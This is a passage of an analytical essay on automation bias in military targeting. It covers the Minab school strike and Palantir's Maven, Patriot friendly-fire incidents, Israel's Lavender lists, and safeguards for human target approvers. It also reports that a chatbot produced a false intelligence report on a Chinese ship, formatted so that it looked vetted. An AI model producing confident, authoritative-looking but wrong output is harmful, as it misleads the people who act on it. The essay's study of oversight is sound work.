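"Some personnel" may not include the officer who approved the target. The officials did not describe what Maven displayed for the Minab site or say that anyone skipped a particular check because of it.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that three of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. On this account, commanders overrode an automated check that had correctly flagged old intelligence, rather than trusting one that had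 wrongly passed it.

Both accounts can be true. Commanders may have known about the warnings in the databases while staff below them worked in Maven and saw none. It is also unclear whether the school's own record carried a warning, since Straight Arrow News reports only that the system flagged "some" Iranian records.

If most of the records were old, the warnings would have done little to single out the school. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and the database marks 800 records as outdated, including all 20 wrong ones. A marked record then has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 2 percent for the whole list. An officer who reviews the targets one at a time has little reason to stop at any particular warning. But together the 800 warnings mean that most of the list needs fresh intelligence, and a commander who overrides them all lets all 20 wrong targets through.

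Most of what matters for over-trust comes from people whose names and evidence are not public.

| Claim about Minab | Basis |
|---|---|
| A fence separated the school from the base years before the strike | Satellite images that news organisations examined |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 in an unlinked tool | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
| Later reviews did not correct the database | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
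| Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed CNN sources |
| Palantir's software was not at fault | A Palantir spokesperson |
| Maven's new re-review function has caught anomalies | One unnamed person |

### Human analysts or software

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for the strike, while many critics in the weeks after it blamed AI. The sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had built over decades, and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who compile the lists. Officials who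 had seen the preliminary inquiry also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

These accounts explain how a school came to have a military label, but not why nobody corrected it. Even if analysts made the original mistake, other staff may have missed it partly because they expected software to find it. Both accounts also date from March, when the formal investigation was only beginning, so the officials who spoke in September had more evidence. But sharing the blame with software may suit a command that approved a disastrous strike, just as blaming the data suits Palantir.

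Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target, according to Military Times. A yes would reveal little about whether the building was military, because an officer could have correctly confirmed only that the coordinates fell on the building in the file and that the building was listed there as military.

### The re-review function and the unreleased investigation

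After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It looks for anything that would disqualify the target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person who described it to Bloomberg said it had already caught some anomalies, but that does not show how many it misses.

The function might have caught the error at Minab if it can read the analyst's remark or a public map, either of which could have revealed the contradiction. If it reads only the targeting database, it would have found a consistent record of a military building. The function makes it more reasonable to expect Maven to spot old intelligence, but staff may also become less careful about errors it can't detect.

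In September, before the Pentagon had published its conclusions, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Iranian towns of Minab and Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding is a non-binding legal judgement and does not establish what an approver saw on a screen.

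The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026). The investigator submitted findings in April, and in May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By mid-October the Pentagon still had not released a report. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Defence bills in both houses of Congress include provisions meant to force its release.

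The delay matters for approvers as well as the public. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used them to avoid mistakes. The sources also said nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage. Either way, officers who kept approving targets after February had little chance to learn how this target was approved.

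### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track, classify and fire at incoming threats with very little human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no valid reply. The board thought the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

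That query works much like a search of the no-strike list. The attack stops only if the aircraft replies, and neither a hostile aircraft nor a friendly one with a broken transponder will reply. The Patriot crew therefore had a wrong alert and a check that wrongly cleared the attack, and they seem to have relied on both. According to the board, they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. John Hawley, an American army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot, later described the crews' trust in the automation as unwarranted and uncritical, and blamed the army's training as well as the operators.

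Other causes contributed. The board found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that training had not prepared the crew for false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which could have given it a better picture of what was in the sky.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur. Iraq fired few missiles by comparison, so a threat alert was weaker evidence of an attack than the crews' training implied.

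The Patriot case shows over-trust more clearly than the Minab case does, because official investigators examined it and the crews acted directly on the software's output. But it is a poor guide to how long approvers look at a target file, because a missile crew that waits for more information may be killed, whereas an officer considering a fixed building can usually wait. A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 may also have involved a Patriot. New Lines Magazine reports that most observers suspect a Kuwaiti-operated battery, but that anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible.

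### Lavender and the 90 percent sample

Israel's Lavender system used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, according to *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified their affiliation correctly in about 90 percent of cases. The army then gave broad approval to use Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war. Officers no longer had to examine why the system had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

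If the account is accurate, the sample in effect cleared the whole list. A result of 90 percent means that about one marked person in ten was wrongly marked, or 3,700 out of 37,000 if the rate held throughout, but it doesn't identify them. The brief review that remained could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. The officers also said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. A sample taken at one threshold provides little evidence about the people added by lowering it.

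This kind of over-trust differs from the automation bias in the experiments, where people were free to check and did so less than they should have. Abraham's sources describe a rule that excused officers from checking, so the people who relied most on the clearance were the commanders who made the rule. In the experiment by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, Israeli personnel were wary of targets that software proposed, which seems to conflict with the officers' accounts. The rule may also explain this difference, because personal wariness doesn't help much if the procedure treats the software's answer as settled.

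The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

Later reporting disputes that denial but also differs from Abraham's account. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that the army had required human intelligence to corroborate Lavender's predictions, which is more checking than Abraham's sources recalled. But the Post's sources said the army relaxed this requirement at the start of the war and some soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. The army was also under pressure to find targets quickly and had loosened its limits on civilian deaths. Both could have led to many civilians being killed even if everyone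 on the list had been a militant.

### A false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article based on four unnamed sources, describes how the military prepared to act on the intelligence. According to Ynet's summary, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), armed personnel were ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials decided to look at the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead.

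An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a ship's cargo list into the chatbot, which combined it with public information and classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

The report's format affected its readers much as a passed check affects approvers, although no software had declared a pass. Military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable, and a standard report normally implies that an analyst has weighed the evidence in it. Acting on this report was a commission error, but readers had no visible reason to suspect that the analyst's work was missing, because the AI had supplied both the conclusion and the professional appearance.

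The analyst relied on the chatbot, and everyone who received the report then relied on the analyst. Weak rules probably contributed. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts who said the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce, and its agencies use different tools under different safety rules. A war fought partly over Iran's nuclear program may also have made the claim easier to believe.

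The late check worked, although officials had already committed people and aircraft to the operation. CNN's sources did not explain what prompted the check. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a confrontation with China, and people are more likely to recheck a decision with such obvious stakes than one about an apparently ordinary naval building among 1,000 other targets. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The military did not respond to CNN's questions.

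### Iran Air 655: the computer was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

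The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that this happened because the crew was under stress and unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, the aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide.

No software cleared Iran Air Flight 655 as a target, but one check by a person gave a wrong result. According to a 1992 Newsweek investigation, a sailor looked for the aircraft in a timetable of civilian flights and missed it, apparently because the Gulf's different time zones confused him. Without a match, the crew could still believe the aircraft was a fighter.

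The display design was also at fault. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read the number on a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. More distrust of the computer would not have saved the airliner, because the captain needed someone to check the crew's reports against the data the system had recorded.

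## Ways to keep the final approval an independent check

An approver with a cleared target usually has the opposite problem from the captain of the Vincennes, and needs someone to check the computer's result against evidence about the building. Changes to the screen, training and workload could make approvers more likely to make this check themselves. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from laboratory studies, and no published trial appears to have tested any of them on people approving real targets.

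### Judging the target before seeing the result

One change is to hide the software's clearance until the approver has recorded a judgement. The approver first reads the target folder and writes down whether the building looks like a communications centre and which document shows it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI suggestions. People recruited online had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates, and a simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants answered before seeing the suggestion, while others had to request it or wait for it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation from the start. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so people who approve targets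 may well ask to have such designs switched off.

Kunar's mammogram experiment also supports judging first, but Goddard's general practitioners answered first too and still abandoned some right answers.

Hiding the result achieves little if only cleared files reach the approver, who can then infer that any file they receive has passed. To prevent this, the force would have to run the checks after the approver has judged the file. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, the approver would read all 1,000 files instead of the 935 that passed, about 7 percent more. Cymek's letter-search experiment gives this order some support, because inspectors who went first found more of the unmarked targets than those who went second.

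Besides adding reading, the new order may lead an approver who has already declared a building to be a barracks to defend that view against a correct flag. A different officer should therefore resolve any flag that appears afterwards. The first judgement may also become a recitation, like the pilot's "Set". Requiring the approver to name the photograph or report that identifies the building makes an empty answer harder to give. Even a few minutes of this may be too long if the target is about to move.

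### A clearance that states its limits

A clearance could also show what the software checked, what it did not check and how old the data was. These invented messages describe the same target.

| Check | Usual message | Fuller message |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | No match | No match within 300 metres; list updated in February; few small towns covered |
| Function of the building | Matches the database | Matches an entry from 2014; nobody has confirmed the use since |
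| Imagery | Recent | Taken last month; nobody has compared it with the description |
| Public maps | (nothing shown) | Not searched |

A message like this might have helped at Minab, by telling staff whether Maven was looking for old intelligence at all.

The experiments suggest that the wording has to be specific. General warnings did not protect most of Lyell's students, or people searching mammograms for rare cancers, but physicians who saw a separate accuracy rating for each case did better. A note such as "Nobody has confirmed the use since 2014" is closer to such a rating than to a general warning, though nobody seems to have tested a list of unchecked items directly.

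To warn approvers about outdated records, the force would have to collect information it may not have, such as the date when someone last confirmed a building's use. If 800 of 1,000 files carry the warning, approvers will soon stop reading it. The force could instead hold those files back until an analyst has compared each description with a new picture. That takes longer, but it does not depend on anyone noticing a warning.

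### Training that includes failures

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. They still did not always check enough, and the size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

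Approvers will rarely see a good check fail, so their training has to include cases where it does. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The effect of training probably depends on the type of failure. Bahner's participants saw wrong diagnoses, which are closer to a wrong recommendation than to a false pass. Skitka's training on automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed but not the number of events they missed when the automation didn't flag them. Target training should therefore include folders that passed every check and are still wrong, such as the clinic with ambulances at the door. Instructors should then show approvers the evidence they missed.

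Kahn and colleagues call automation bias primarily a matter of human factors and training. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, put more weight on incentives, institutions and political pressure. The medical trials suggest that training may not be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of instruction on AI still did much worse when the model's advice was wrong. Training also takes senior officers away from their work, and they would need more of it whenever a change to the software affected its errors.

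### Answering for accuracy

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. Accountability for other aspects, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit. An approver whose superiors ask mainly how many targets are ready by noon is accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

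Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Merely naming someone would not reproduce the conditions of the experiment, because its participants expected to explain themselves whether or not anything went wrong. According to a War on the Rocks commentary on Western targeting, commanders have every incentive to want good safeguards because their careers and perhaps their freedom are at risk. That incentive is weak if most mistakes never come to light.

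A supervisor could lead approvers to expect to account for their decisions by picking a few signed files each week and asking what the photographs showed. The questions should cover correct approvals as well as mistakes. This takes time and may make approvers too cautious, because those who fear the interview may send back sound targets. Holding approvers accountable is also unfair, and probably useless, if they had two minutes and no access to the original reports.

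### Planted errors

Airport security services test baggage screeners by adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener responds and then learns that the weapon was a test. Planting errors among the targets sent for approval could likewise give approvers practice at finding wrong targets and let the force directly estimate how often approvers catch them.

The benefit of planting errors may be narrow. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, extra trials containing one letter helped people find that letter much more than they helped them find the other. A force that plants only mistyped coordinates may therefore do little to help approvers find other kinds of error. The tests also have to be fairly frequent, because a single test a year would hardly change what an approver expects to see.

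An airport screener who misses a test image of a weapon does no harm, because the weapon was never in the bag. But a false target file planted to test an approver contains coordinates, and an approver who misses the error authorises an attack on them. If the file describes a real clinic as a barracks, the clinic's safety depends on another step removing the file before anyone assigns a weapon. That step could fail if staff copy the file to another system, or if an aircraft crew receives the target before the removal message arrives. The false entry could also stay in the database and mislead analysts years later.

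Using test coordinates in the open sea would be safer, but an approver who looks at a map would recognise the test. Approvers who know that tests exist may also assume that a strange file is a test and that somebody will stop it anyway.

Tests should therefore run on a separate training network that cannot send orders to weapons, and should use old target folders or new ones about invented places. Approvers could work through a few of these folders each month with their usual staff. They would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully, so the results would be closer to their best performance than to their usual one. The surprise tests during headquarters exercises described earlier would give more realistic results, but less often.

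### Random full re-reviews

In a full re-review, a separate team investigates a cleared and signed target from scratch, without seeing the earlier results and using a source the software did not use.

Re-reviews stop few errors directly. If 12 of 943 passed targets are wrong and the team re-examines a random 5 percent before the strikes, its sample will include fewer than one of the 12 on average. Re-reviews are mainly useful for measuring how many errors get through. If the team investigates 300 targets and finds nothing wrong, the force can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its signed targets are wrong, provided the team would have recognised any errors. At two working days per target, the 300 investigations take 600 days of skilled work.

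Re-reviews may also make approvers more careful. In Cymek's monitoring experiment, partners checked better when they expected individual feedback, which is a reason to tell each approver the results of the re-review of their own files.

A good result can tempt approvers to stop examining individual targets, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender's lists. It is also weak evidence about next month's list if the district or the software has changed.

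### Limits on approvals per hour

Limiting each approver to four targets an hour allows an average of 15 minutes for each file. At that rate, 1,000 targets need 250 hours of approvers' time, or 25 approvers working ten hours each. An army that wants to strike all of them on the first day of a war can still do so if it starts earlier or appoints more approvers. Most of the work on fixed sites can be done weeks in advance, with a short check for changes just before the attack. The limit causes the most difficulty with mobile targets, which may disappear before they are approved.

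No experiment shows that such a limit would raise approvers' catch rate. Lyell's students had no time limit and still looked up less information when the software was on. A limit allows proper review, but other safeguards are needed to make it likely. A limit more certainly restrains the number of targets, which could otherwise grow enough to cancel the gain from good software.

The force also has to decide what counts as one approval. American doctrine lets a joint force commander approve a whole prioritised list at once, so "four approvals an hour" could mean four lists of 200 targets each. A useful rule would count individual targets, name the officer who must examine each one, and allow exceptions for troops under attack. It should also require those exceptions to be recorded, to discourage officers from avoiding the limit by calling routine targets urgent.

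### Questions the software does not answer

An approver who receives the same data and the same question as the software can easily repeat its answer. The form could instead require information that no automated check has supplied. For the communications centre, the approver might have to state who uses the front entrance, what the building was before the war, or what evidence would show that it is a clinic.

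A War on the Rocks commentary describes a division of this kind in British targeting. The legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser whether it should. In its hypothetical example, a commander is hiding near an important cultural site while taking part in secret ceasefire talks. Striking him may be lawful and still destroy the talks, and no rule settles how to weigh the two.

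Humans are well placed to judge the political effect of an attack, but doing so would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. An approver could think hard about the political effect of bombing a naval building without asking whether the building was naval. The form therefore needs at least one question about the target's identity, which must be answered from a source outside the database.

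Twenty such questions would turn the form into another checklist. Two or three that vary from file to file would be harder to answer from memory. Analysts would need time to write them for each target, and some answers would require new intelligence. There is no direct experimental evidence for this safeguard. The argument for it is based on the finding that people and software tend to fail together when they use the same source.

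### How to recognise a weak signature

Critics sometimes point out that approvers reject almost nothing. That proves little. If p is the share of wrong targets among the files an approver receives, k is the approver's catch rate and f is the share of sound targets they return, the rejection rate is

pk + (1 − p)f

A perfect approver who receives 935 files, 4 of them with wrong targets, and returns only those 4 has a rejection rate of 0.4 percent. Very different approvers can also have the same rejection rate, as when three of them each return 5 of 1,000 files.

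| Approver | Wrong targets received | Wrong targets returned | Sound targets returned | Rejection rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 0% |

A high rejection rate does not prove that the approver is checking files independently. An approver who returns every tenth file without reading any of them will reject 10 percent of files and catch, on average, 10 percent of the faulty ones.

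Time per target is more informative when it is very short. Nobody can read a target folder in 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each person. A long time is weaker evidence of a careful check, since the students who inspected circuit boards after the robot took as long as the others but found fewer defects. The approver may also have been on the phone while the file was open.

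A log of sources opened can show that an approver never looked at the photograph. The log should distinguish original evidence from text copied out of the database, because opening five documents that repeat one old record provides almost no additional evidence. Like the time spent on a review, the log doesn't show what the approver noticed. Many of the prescribing students opened the right drug entry and still missed the error.

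Planting errors comes closest to measuring how often an approver catches mistakes, though only for the kinds of error planted. A precise estimate also requires many planted errors. If an approver catches 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, but the plausible range is about 56 to 94 percent.

A force could test whether approvers check a target less carefully when they see that the software has cleared it. It would hide the green clearance mark on a random share of cleared files, then compare how many photographs approvers open per file with and without the mark. If they open fewer when they see it, the mark has replaced some of their own scrutiny. The software's checks would still run and any flag would still stop the target, so the test would add no wrong targets to the queue. The unmarked files must also include some that the software has not yet checked, so that approvers cannot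 guess the hidden result. The test would not show how many errors approvers miss, because real errors are too rare.

All of these measures become less reliable once approvers know that their careers depend on them. For example, approvers will learn to open every document in a folder without reading it, which takes a few seconds.

### What the American rules cover

The main Pentagon policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The first version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as remotely operated armed drones, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Weapons under the Directive must allow commanders and operators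 to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments and the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the Directive for leaving out software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected these systems on the mistaken assumption that a human decision at the end preserves human judgement. A target list or a no-strike search is not a weapon, so the rules that govern a missile may not apply to the software that cleared its target.

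One proposal would have the Pentagon extend the Directive to decision-support systems and require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, legal review of the software, and logs that investigators can read. The extra human review would not cover targets that analysts nominate, although an automated check can wrongly pass those too. More reviews also help little if every reviewer sees the same green marks from the automated checks.

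President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the Directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, followed by annual reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. A clearer definition of autonomy would not by itself extend the Directive to software that needs a person's approval before it acts.

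According to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, the memorandum requires officials to develop a curriculum that teaches national security staff about the capabilities and limits of AI. This requirement is more relevant here than the provision holding commanders accountable at every level, which concerns the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, not the accuracy of targets.

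Staff do not always follow guidance after it is adopted. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report covers ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions. Ten projects are a small sample, but a force that does not monitor a check after deployment cannot know what share of errors it catches in use.

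### The Political Declaration and the United Nations talks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a set of voluntary commitments that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. In a clause that Kahn and colleagues quote, it calls on states to train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand what the systems can and cannot do, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

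An approver who relies on targeting software is a user of military AI, so the clause covers people whom Directive 3000.09 omits. But it lets states decide what the training contains and does not require them to test whether the training works, so a slideshow about automation bias might be enough. Human Rights Watch criticises such initiatives for abstract language about responsibility that may obscure the duties states already have under international law.

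The United Nations text comes from talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Kahn and colleagues, a provisional draft from May 2025 included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This wording is broader than the Declaration's clause because it could include changes to software and workload as well as training.

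The draft is not binding, and its wording on automation bias could still change. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the expert group later reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without deciding its legal status. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

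Even a binding treaty might not apply to target approval, since the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that the long debate about human control has encouraged a mistaken belief that human authorisation guarantees real judgement. She distinguishes software that presents information for a person to assess from software that delivers a finished target profile, and thinks the second kind prevents the approver from understanding the context. That claim is stronger than the experiments support, since cadets and Israeli personnel did not simply accept the machine's output. But her distinction supports showing approvers the original photographs and reports before any conclusion.

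Separate United Nations exchanges in June 2026 covered military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's briefing for them focused on decision-support systems, so these exchanges may prove more relevant to approvers than the better-known talks on autonomous weapons.

### Better checks or slower approval

Some people want better automated checks. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that Western forces cannot maintain their present form of human oversight at the speed AI allows, and should redesign it. It proposes adding an AI to the process to challenge every recommended target, testing it against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Maven's new function for rechecking intelligence is a more modest automated check.

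Human review failed in some of the best-known cases. Several reviewers looked at the target in Belgrade and at the building in Minab, and neither group corrected the mistake. A proposal to add another officer should explain why that officer would see what the others missed. A program that compares every target with public maps would at least check the thousandth file as reliably as the first.

An AI system used to challenge another would help less if both read the same records, and its failure to object would count as one more clearance. War on the Rocks acknowledges that automation bias may grow as the systems improve, that software can narrow the options a commander sees, and that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time it saves. It treats these as design problems. It also calls for the systems to remain auditable, citing the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in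 Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed.

Others want fewer targets or slower approval. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules that keep the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle. Küsters and Conradie argue that precise identification is worth little if the number of targets and the pace of attack leave too little time to catch errors. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

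Küsters and Conradie say there is no evidence that AI-enabled targeting, as forces now use it, reduces civilian casualties, but their evidence that it does harm is uneven. They wrote in April that Claude had almost certainly identified the Minab school as a target, but later reporting traced the mistake to an old database entry. A moratorium on AI might leave ordinary database searches in place, and approvers can over-trust those too. People may also die if slower approval lets an enemy launch missiles that an earlier strike would have destroyed.

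Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate the reported AI failures at Minab and in the aborted boarding of the Chinese ship, and for more public disclosure of the findings. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish those failures. The investigations could supply facts that both sides lack.

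The two positions conflict less than their advocates suggest. In the earlier model, good software reduces mistaken strikes if the target list stays the same length, but not if the list grows enough. A force could therefore adopt both better checks and a limit on the number of targets, and raise the limit only after random re-reviews had shown that a smaller share of targets was wrong.

How far it should rise is harder to settle. With the good software in that model, a force could process about 2.2 times as many nominations before mistaken strikes rose back to their old number. A commander might call that an improvement, because the force would hit more military targets with the same number of mistakes. Human Rights Watch argues that AI must not lower the standard of civilian protection, and by that argument the force should use at least part of the gain to make fewer mistakes.
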